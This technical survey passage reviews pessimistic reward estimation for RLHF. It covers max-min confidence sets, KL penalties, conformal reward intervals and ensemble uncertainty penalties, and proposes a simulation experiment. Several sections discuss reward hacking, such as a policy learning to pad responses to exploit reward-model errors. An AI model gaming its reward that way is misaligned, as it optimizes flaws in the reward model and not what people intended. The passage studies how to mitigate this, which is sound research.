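1. Fit θ̂ with the Bradley–Terry loss, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the feature differences z in the data.
2. Form the set of all weights θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂) ≤ f².
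3. For each policy, let z̄ be its average feature vector over all prompts, minus a fixed reference vector v. Choose the policy for which the minimum of θ · z̄ over the set is highest.

The set is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions along which the compared responses often differed, and long in directions along which they rarely did. The minimum in step 3 has an exact formula:

θ̂ · z̄ − f · √(z̄ᵀΣ⁻¹z̄)

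This is the estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. If Σ has no inverse, a small multiple of the identity matrix is added to it. The radius f is of order √(d/n)/γ for d features and n comparisons, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. If rewards can differ by up to 5, γ is 0.0066 and the radius is 38 times what it would be if all rewards were nearly equal, so the published set can be very wide.

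The proof is short. Let J be a policy's true average reward, Ĵ its worst-case reward, π* the best policy and π̂ the chosen one. The loss from choosing π̂ is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. If the set contains the true weights, the third is also at most zero, because the worst case cannot exceed the truth. Only the first bracket remains, and it is at most

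2f · √(z̄*ᵀΣ⁻¹z̄*)

where z̄* belongs to the best policy. The square root is the coverage term. It is small if the data contain many comparisons along the direction that separates the best policy from v. The data can be uninformative about bad policies, whereas a policy that simply maximizes the estimated reward can lose a lot by overrating one of them. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of π*, so π̂ is nearly as good as every policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case.

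### One comparison among thousands

They illustrate the difference with four responses to a single prompt. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if 2 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
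| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The annotator prefers response 2 in the last comparison with probability 27%. No other comparison involves the first weight, so the fit makes this weight as large as the limit on the weight vector's length allows. The last column shows the result for large n. The plain rule then picks response 1 and loses 1.0 compared with response 4. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not help, and the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

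Now take v = 0, the feature vector of response 3, so that response 3 has a worst-case reward of zero. If the set contains the true weights, responses 1 and 2 have worst-case rewards of at most −0.9 and −1. The pessimistic rule therefore picks response 3, or response 4 once the data show that the second weight is positive, and loses at most 0.1. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank as n grew, while the plain policy's did not.

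The reference vector v matters because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never varies, so its weight is unknown, and with v = 0 both responses get a very large penalty for it. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

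That advice fails in their own four-response example. Relative to response 2, the most common one, the worst-case reward of response 1 depends only on the second weight, which the data determine well. The worst-case rewards of responses 3 and 4 also depend on the first weight, and a single comparison, whatever its outcome, cannot rule out a large positive value for that weight. The pessimistic rule now always picks response 1 or 2 and loses about 1, a mistake the plain rule makes only 27% of the time. The theorem still holds, but its coverage term is about √n, so it guarantees nothing. Zhu and colleagues' remark that subtracting v leaves the policy unchanged is true of the plain rule but not of the pessimistic one, whose penalty depends on the distance from v. In effect, the policy falls back on v when the data are uninformative, so v should represent behaviour known to be acceptable, for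 example through the average features of the reference policy π₀.

### What the KL penalty already does

Language model training normally includes a penalty for moving away from π₀. Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as a justification for this penalty, and later work examines whether it is enough by itself. Below, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η = 1/τ, so a large η means a weak penalty.

The case for relying on the KL penalty comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They use the estimated reward as it stands, without a confidence set. The regularized policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(ηr), so it can multiply or divide the probability of any response by at most e^η. Data that cover π₀ therefore also cover every policy that training could produce, to within that factor. The penalty also makes the loss proportional to the square of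 the errors in the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they prove that

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons are enough to come within ε of the best regularized value with probability 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the data cover π₀. Without the penalty, the number would grow like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The drawback is the exponential: the factor 6η · e^(2η+1) is about 120 for η = 1 and about 80 billion for η = 10. Their experiments use η = 1 and new comparisons collected during training, so they do not test the plain estimate against pessimism on a fixed dataset.

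Pessimism can remove the exponential. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that it keeps the 1/ε rate even if the data cover only the best policy. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out the exact rates for a finite list of S prompts with A responses each, using noisy ratings instead of comparisons. For a response with m ratings, they subtract √(4 log(2SA/δ)/m) from its average rating and then compute the regularized policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is of order

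ηSAC*/n if η is below √(n/(SAC*)), and √(SAC*/n) otherwise

where C* is the largest factor by which the best regularized policy raises the probability of any response. They also prove that no method can do better, again up to logarithmic factors.

C* can be as large as e^η, so in the worst case the pessimistic guarantee also worsens exponentially as the penalty weakens, though more slowly than the plain estimate's factor of e^(2η+1). Pessimism has the greatest advantage when the penalty is weak but π₀ already gives the best responses fairly often. If π₀ gives ten responses with equal probability, C* is at most 10 however weak the penalty is, while e^(2η+1) is about 1.3 billion at η = 10. These factors come from upper bounds, and the plain estimate may do better than its bound.

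Coverage is the more practical issue. In the four-response example with τ = 1 and a uniform π₀, the unlucky fit lowers the average true reward from −0.45 to −0.74. The penalty limits the loss, since the unpenalized policy would get −0.9. Collecting more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not remove the remaining loss. Wu and colleagues' theorem does not apply because response 4 never appears in the data.

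In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) use neither pessimism nor a KL penalty. They prove that the expected loss falls exponentially in n if the compared pairs span all feature differences, and that otherwise no method can guarantee that the loss goes to zero. The pairs in the four-response example span all the differences, but Chen and Tan hold each pair's share of the data fixed as n grows. In the example, the share of the pair with responses 2 and 3 falls like 1/n. If that pair made up even 1% of the data, the plain fit would eventually get the first weight right.

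Another option is to replace the KL penalty with a strongly convex divergence, such as chi-squared. Zhao and colleagues prove that the plain estimate then reaches the 1/ε rate without pessimism or any coverage condition. The KL divergence is not strongly convex in this sense because its curvature shrinks toward zero as π/π₀ grows. Pessimism remains common in theoretical work on fixed datasets, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses it under a privacy constraint.

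### When pessimism is only a larger penalty

Zhu and colleagues do not analyse the max–min rule with a KL penalty, but the penalised objective has a simple solution in one case. Suppose the reward is linear, each prompt's responses have normally distributed features under π₀, and the comparisons are between pairs of responses drawn from π₀. Let v be the average feature vector of π₀.

The objective is linear in θ and concave in the policy, so one can exchange the maximum and the minimum. For fixed weights θ, the best regularized policy improves on π₀ by θᵀΣθ/(4τ). The least favourable weights are those in the ellipsoid that make this smallest:

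(1 − f/s) · θ̂, where s = √(θ̂ᵀΣθ̂)

These weights point in the same direction as θ̂ but are shorter, so pessimism has the same effect as a larger τ. If f is one fifth of s, the typical size of an estimated reward difference, pessimism multiplies all rewards by 0.8, which is equivalent to raising τ by 25%. If f is at least s, the policy stays at π₀.

If the comparisons come from the model about to be trained, a well-chosen KL weight may have most of the effect of a confidence set. Pessimism changes the direction of training if the comparisons come from other models, if the features are far from normally distributed, or if a separate penalty is subtracted from each response's reward, as in Zhao et al. and Ji et al.

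### From an ellipsoid to a cone

The ellipsoid is centred on the Bradley–Terry fit. In the population with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1), it shrinks around a direction 13 degrees from the average weights. Once it excludes the average weights, the third bracket in the proof can be positive and the guarantee no longer holds. Under symmetric heterogeneity, a confidence set for the sign estimator avoids this bias. The work on pessimism does not use such sets, and the work on cube-root inference constructs sets but does not train policies on them. The rest of this section combines the two, with results derived here unless a source is named.

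Take a cone of all directions within an angle r of the estimated direction θ̂, which has length 1. If a feature vector z, measured from v, makes an angle φ with θ̂, the least favourable direction in the cone makes an angle of φ + r with it. As long as φ + r is at most 180 degrees, the worst-case reward is |z| · cos(φ + r), or

cos r · (θ̂ · z) − sin r · |z⊥|

where z⊥ is the part of z at right angles to θ̂.

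Suppose the estimate is (1, 0) and r is 10 degrees. Response A has features (1.2, 3) and response B has (1, 0). The plain rule prefers A, with a score of 1.2 against 1. The worst-case scores are

A: 0.985 × 1.2 − 0.174 × 3 = 0.66
B: 0.985 × 1 = 0.98

so the cautious rule prefers B, and would do so for any r above 3.8 degrees. Under the direction in the cone least favourable to A, choosing B gains 0.32. Under the most favourable one, A is worth 1.70 and choosing B loses 0.72. The rule ignores that second possibility, so caution can cost more than it saves. The choice also depends on v, because the cone leaves this pair undecided. With v at A's features, the cautious rule would stay with A.

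The three-bracket argument also applies to the cone. Two directions in the cone are at most 2 sin r apart, so if the cone contains the true direction, the loss is at most 2 sin r · |z̄*|. When r is of order (d/n)^(1/3), so is this bound. Unlike the ellipsoid, a round cone does not reflect which directions the data cover. The guarantee also covers only sampling error, so a cautious policy still follows a clear majority that is wrong on average.

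### A KL weight without a scale

The cone contains only directions, so its worst-case rewards have no units. Aouad and colleagues note that in ordinary training with a linear reward, the direction determines the policy only up to a rescaling of τ. The same is true of the cautious policies.

One solution is to fix a divergence budget K instead of τ. Maximizing the worst-case reward subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K gives the same policy whatever the scale of the reward. But the developer still has to choose K, and the comparisons do not show when a further gain in reward stops being worth the extra divergence.

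Another option is to keep the estimated direction and fit only its length with the Bradley–Terry loss. Disagreement among annotators makes choices look more random, so the fitted length is too short. In the population with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1) and standard normal features, it converges to about 0.61, although the average weights have length 1. The policy would then behave as if τ were about 1.6 times its intended value. This error makes the policy more cautious than intended, and collecting more comparisons will not correct it.

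### Small ranking loss, larger policy loss

The expected 0-1 loss rises with the square of the angular error, so an error of order n^(−1/3) adds only order n^(−2/3) to the ranking loss on pairs like those in the data. For n = 200,000 and ignoring constants, the angular error is 0.017 and the excess loss is 0.0003. A developer who monitors held-out accuracy would see almost no room for improvement.

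A policy can lose much more, because an optimizer selects responses with high estimated rewards instead of drawing pairs at random, and these responses can lie far from the data in directions perpendicular to θ̂. If A has a slightly higher estimated reward than B but differs from it by 3 in such a direction, an angular error of 0.017 can make A's true reward 0.05 lower than B's. This loss is proportional to the angular error, so it is of order n^(−1/3).

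With a strong KL penalty, the argument of Wu and colleagues bounds the regularized loss by η times the average squared error of the reward, which is of order η · n^(−2/3) if the policy stays where features have their usual size. With a weak penalty, the rate returns to the slower n^(−1/3). These rates parallel the 1/n and n^(−1/2) that Ji and colleagues prove for ratings, but no comparable theorem establishes them here.

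### Searching an irregular set

The held-out sets of Takatsu and Kuchibhotla can be non-convex or disconnected. The guarantee still holds for a linear reward, because the minimum of θ · z̄ over a set equals the minimum over its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it.

The minimum reward over the set is hard to find. A search that misses part of the set overestimates the worst-case reward, and the optimizer tends to find policies for which the overestimate is large. Sampling members of the set at random works poorly in high dimensions. With 2,880 features, a random direction on the edge of the cone tilts mostly in ways that don't affect the reward for a given z. The least favourable of 1,000 such directions gives, on average, only about 6% of the penalty sin r · |z⊥|.

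With few features, a developer can avoid the search by choosing from a short list of finished policies, for example one for each of several KL weights. A policy's average advantage over π₀ is a single number, so the developer can use the reshaped bootstrap to compute a lower confidence limit for it, with a Bonferroni correction to make the limits hold jointly across the list. This protects only the final choice, because the optimizer may already have exploited errors in the reward while producing the policies.

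### One worst case or many

If the set of rewards is too wide, the policy stays at π₀. The width at which this happens depends on whether one takes the minimum over the set separately for each response or once for the whole policy.

Suppose each prompt has a reference response and one alternative, the difference z between their features has 2,880 independent standard normal entries, and the cone's angle r is 10 degrees. Almost every such pair is then undecided, so a rule that considers each response separately keeps the reference response for almost every prompt.

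Now evaluate a whole policy that switches to the alternative whenever its estimated advantage is positive. The average estimated gain is 0.40 per prompt. The parts at right angles to θ̂ point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so over M prompts the average gain in the worst case is about

0.39 − 6.6/√M

This is positive for more than about 280 prompts and reaches 0.33 for 10,000. Most of the apparent loss from caution came from allowing a different worst-case direction for every prompt, although there is only one true direction. The rule of Zhu and colleagues avoids this loss by taking the minimum once for the whole policy.

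With a KL penalty and many evenly spread, normally distributed responses, the whole-policy rule multiplies the estimated reward by cos r. This is equivalent to raising τ by 1.5% when r is 10 degrees and by 34% when r is 41.6 degrees, the error in the sign estimator's experiment, so here too a KL penalty alone would be enough. If some features vary much more than others, the least favourable weights give those features less influence, an effect that a larger τ cannot reproduce.

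The whole-policy rule protects only the average over prompts. If the estimate is exactly 10 degrees off, the policy in this example still picks the worse response for 5.6% of prompts. With a set this wide, a developer who needs a guarantee for each prompt would have to use a policy that hardly differs from π₀.

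## Tests of reward uncertainty in language-model training

The max–min guarantee requires a confidence set that contains the true reward. In practice, developers who penalize uncertainty usually use a rougher measure, such as the disagreement among a few reward models. Nearly all their experiments use smooth losses, so the results provide little evidence about intervals for the sign estimator. The results can still help show whether better-calibrated uncertainty leads to better policies.

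### Comparing the estimates themselves

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four methods. Each assigns a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and sets bounds on the reward at r ± βu.

| Method | How it works | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks score features from a frozen language model | Standard deviation of the 20 scores |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small changes to the language model's own weights | Standard deviation of the 8 scores |
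| Dropout | A DPO policy scores each response 20 times, with different features randomly set to zero | Standard deviation of the 20 implied rewards |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear reward on frozen features, with a normal prior on its weights | √(zᵀH⁻¹z) |

In the last row, z is the response's feature vector, and H is the sum of the outer products of each feature difference in the data with itself, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.

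The factor β is 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. It is not a confidence level. The Bayesian method also leaves the logistic weights, which are at most ¼, out of H to save computation, so in directions that the comparisons cover well, u is at most half the usual standard error. Multiplying by β halves it again. Even if the model were correct, an interval of a quarter of a standard error on either side would contain the true value only about 20% of the time.

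For pairs, the bounds err in the other direction and are too wide. The upper bound on the probability of preferring A to B is σ(upper bound for A − lower bound for B), which, like the intervals of Liu, Lu and Sun, ignores errors that the two scores share. If both scores have the same u and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula allows for about 4.5 times as much error in the difference as it should.

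*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

T and F are the shares of predictions that are correct and wrong, and CT and CF are the shares that are confidently correct and confidently wrong. With 80% accuracy, zero-width intervals score 0.40, while intervals that leave 35% of pairs undecided and give confident but wrong predictions on 5% score 0.58.

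There are also two calibration measures. One groups pairs by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the observed share of choices. The other measures how far the observed share exceeds the upper bound. Neither measure is coverage, and the second would be zero if the upper bound were 1 for every pair.

The researchers started from general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork versions with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained these models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04, but errors rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

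The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but it trailed the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Both methods with frozen features did much better with Skywork models. Gains from size shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. An interval built on frozen features omits the error from features that don't capture what people care about, so it makes sense that better features helped more than a different interval. The study did not train any policies.

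### Coverage of ratings

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build intervals with a coverage guarantee. They use numerical ratings of single responses instead of comparisons:

1. Train a model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of a response's rating, and use the median as its reward.
2. For each m, find the shortest block of m neighbouring gaps between quantiles.
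3. For each of n held-out responses, record how many gaps the block needs before it contains the actual rating.
4. Sort these n numbers and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Use blocks with that many gaps as 90% intervals for new responses.

This is a form of conformal prediction. If a new rated response comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the number of gaps it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 numbers. The interval therefore contains its rating at least 90% of the time, no matter how poor the quantile model is.

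The guarantee covers the next observed rating, not the true reward. Suppose people's ratings of a response are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A 90% interval for the next rating extends at least 1.645 on either side of the mean, however much data there is. With 100 ratings, a 90% interval for the mean extends only about 0.16 on either side. Comparison data contain no ratings, so step 3 requires collecting some.

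The guarantee is also an average over responses. If 10% of the held-out responses are padded with empty phrases and the model overrates all of them, the intervals can miss every one and still have 90% coverage. A policy that learns to write only padded responses would then reduce coverage to zero. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response, but only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and new responses still come from the same source. They acknowledge that a large shift during training could make the intervals unreliable.

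They designed the intervals for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group. In their example, a padded response scores 20 and a good one 8, in a group with a mean of 9. The padded response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15, so the policy learns to pad. Their method changes the advantage to

S/(S + Nᵢ) · (rᵢ − μ)/√S

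where μ is the group's mean reward, Nᵢ is a noise variance computed from the response's interval, and S is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance, with a small positive minimum. A wide interval moves the advantage towards zero. This is not pessimism, because it also softens the penalty on an uncertain response with a low score.

Pan and colleagues define uncertainty as the half-width of the interval, but their training formula divides the full width by 1.645 to get the standard deviation of the noise. For a normal distribution, it should divide the half-width, so the formula makes the noise variance four times too large. S therefore falls to its minimum once the typical half-width exceeds 0.82 standard deviations of the group's rewards, instead of 1.645, and the model then learns almost nothing from that group.

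To test the uncertainty estimates, they kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in ratings the predictions explained:

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

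The gains over the best competitor are small, and they could come from either the predictions or the uncertainty, since each method supplies both. The experiments do not measure coverage. Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking (exploitation of the reward model's errors) in their abstract, but all their results are for reward models, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

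### What comparisons leave open

Another approach gives each response a reward distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, where s represents disagreement among people, not sampling error. In the Gaussian version, the probability of preferring A to B is

Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

Doubling the mean and standard deviation of every reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude that comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the variances.

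Their remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels to single responses, recording whether the response is better than a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the probabilities of a yes are q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and r = τ₁ + s · Φ⁻¹(q₁)

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes them with probabilities of 84% and 50% has r = 1 and s = 1. If the first probability is 69% instead, r is still 1 but s is 2.

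In the experiments, the labels came from an existing reward model or a DeepSeek model acting as judge. A single judge's score doesn't directly show how much people disagree, so s may partly measure how hard the judge is to predict. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% with the Bradley–Terry loss, 73.2% with the Gaussian model, and 78.4% to 82.1% with the extra labels. The competing models received no such labels, so some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger judge.

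Fang and colleagues also used the rewards to choose among several responses. Ranking responses by a low quantile of their reward distribution, r − ks, selected better ones than ranking by the mean, according to a separate "gold" reward model. This supports penalizing spread, but fixing the scale cannot explain the improvement, because doubling every r and s leaves the ranking by r − ks unchanged. The scale does matter if the penalty is on the variance, r − λs², because doubling every r and s then affects the ranking in the same way as doubling λ.

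### Ensembles and the size of the penalty

In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble's members: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last two, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 but warned that members can share the same errors. Their paper's subtitle states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

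Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

−τ · log(average of exp(−r/τ) over the members)

The formula approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ shrinks to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. They set τ equal to the KL weight for simplicity, which leaves no λ to tune. However, the normal version can be far too cautious. If eight members give a response a score of 2 and two give it −1, then at τ = 0.1 the exact formula gives −0.84 while the normal version gives −5.8, far below any member's score.

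Tuning λ may also compensate for poor calibration. If an ensemble's standard deviations are all twice as large as they should be, its variances are four times too large, and dividing λ by four gives the same policy that correct values would have given. If the variance is the same for every response, the penalty has no effect on the policy because it lowers every reward equally. Once a developer has tuned λ, all that can matter is whether the uncertainty is larger for responses whose rewards are less reliable.

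Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, tested whether disagreement among preference models predicts their errors. They trained five models on separate sets of prompts and treated a language model's judgments as the truth. Accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% on the tenth with the most. Disagreement was higher for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. Close comparisons may explain part of this, because predicted probabilities near one half have more room to vary and are also more often wrong.

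They then trained two policies to produce comparisons, one to lower disagreement and the other to raise it. About a third of the new comparisons exceeded a threshold that only a tenth had exceeded before training. Those comparisons contained just under half of the errors, so a penalty based on the threshold would have missed the rest. Training a policy for high reward with such a penalty favors errors on which the members agree.

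### Policies trained with a penalty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiplied the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward. For each combination of language model and reward source, they trained 80 policies this way and 80 with the ordinary penalty. In the experiment with GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, they used a larger reward model to supply the true reward. The average true reward hardly changed, at 0.34 compared with 0.31, but its variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%.

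The share also fell in six other combinations, in one case only from 48% to 41%. In these six, a language model gave each response an interval on a scale of 1 to 100, training used a random point from the interval as the reward, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The variances therefore described the noise exactly, which is not guaranteed for any real reward model. Judging by the reported means and variances, the improvements over the reference policy were also only about 0.2 points or less.

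The variance-weighted penalty's advantage may also come from its greater strength. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times the ordinary one. The main comparison does not include a policy with an equally strong penalty applied evenly across responses. Banerjee and colleagues found that the advantage shrank when responses had similar variances, which suggests that varying the penalty across responses matters. But they made the variances similar by narrowing the reward scale, which also weakens the penalty.

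In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared several penalties in the same set-up. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had GPT-4o-mini judge its responses against GPT-4o's. Their own model, PURM, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Training step |
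|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no penalty | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Model with several heads, weighted towards the lowest score | 40.7% | 832 |
| PURM with its penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The three ensemble rules peaked at the same step, so averaging alone delayed overoptimization as much as penalizing disagreement did. Their win rates differ by only about three points, and the table has no error bars.

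PURM's result is the best evidence that the quality of the uncertainty matters. PURM's uncertainty rose as the researchers reversed more of the training labels, up to half, and then fell, as it should. It was also higher on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ensemble showed neither pattern. But the researchers tried penalty weights of 0, 10 and 50 for PURM and reported the best result, while they kept the ensemble's weight at the 0.5 used in earlier work. With PURM's weight at 50, the policy failed to learn properly.

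PURM's penalty depends on a response's mean reward as well as its uncertainty, because it measures how much the response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses. If all standard deviations are 1, two responses with equal means have an overlap of 1, but the overlap falls to 0.14 when their means differ by 4. With a penalty weight of 10, a response with an unusually high mean can therefore gain up to 8.6 points relative to a typical one without being any more certain. This bonus may partly explain why Sun and colleagues found that penalizing the standard deviation directly worked less well.

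None of these experiments shows that better calibration leads to better policies. *RewardUQ* measures calibration without training policies, and the policy experiments do not measure coverage. The policy experiments suggest that a rough uncertainty penalty can make training safer, though a stronger KL penalty or plain averaging might achieve much of the same effect.

### The missing experiment

To separate calibration from general caution, one could use simulated annotators and a reward model trained with the 0-1 loss:

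1. Take ten features from a frozen language model and choose average weights θ̄, so that the true reward of any response is known. Create annotators in pairs with weights θ̄ + ε and θ̄ − ε, so that symmetric heterogeneity holds exactly.
2. Draw 200 datasets of 20,000 comparisons each, with a new annotator for every comparison, and fit the sign estimator to each dataset.
3. For each response, compute a lower confidence limit for its advantage over the reference policy's average response. Use the ordinary bootstrap, the reshaped bootstrap and Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's held-out set, and add a Wald interval from the Bradley–Terry fit.
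4. Measure coverage, both for typical responses and for those with the highest estimated rewards.
5. Train a policy on each set of lower limits and record its true reward and how often it does worse than the reference policy.

With 200 datasets, coverage near 95% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Step 5 can start with a fixed list of responses for each prompt, so that the best policy can be computed exactly, without the noise of reinforcement learning. A smaller run with PPO would then show what happens when the policy can find new responses. The sign estimator does not determine the scale of the reward, so the policies should be compared at equal divergence from the reference policy.

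Tests of an uncertainty penalty need two controls. The first trains on the estimated reward without that penalty and is compared at the same KL divergence, which shows what a stronger KL penalty achieves by itself. The second keeps the uncertainty penalties but shuffles them among the responses to each prompt. If the shuffled penalties work as well, the uncertainty estimates contribute nothing.

The test should also run each method twice, once with its penalty as computed and once with the penalty multiplied by a factor tuned on separate prompts. If the method with better-calibrated intervals performs better only without tuning, its benefit is that the developer doesn't have to search for that factor. If it still performs better when both methods are tuned, it identifies the risky responses more accurately.

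The two bootstraps give the clearest comparison, because their intervals had similar lengths but very different coverage in the simulations of Cattaneo and colleagues. If this holds with ten features, a penalty based only on the spread of the refits might produce nearly the same policies for both, so training has to use the lower limits themselves.
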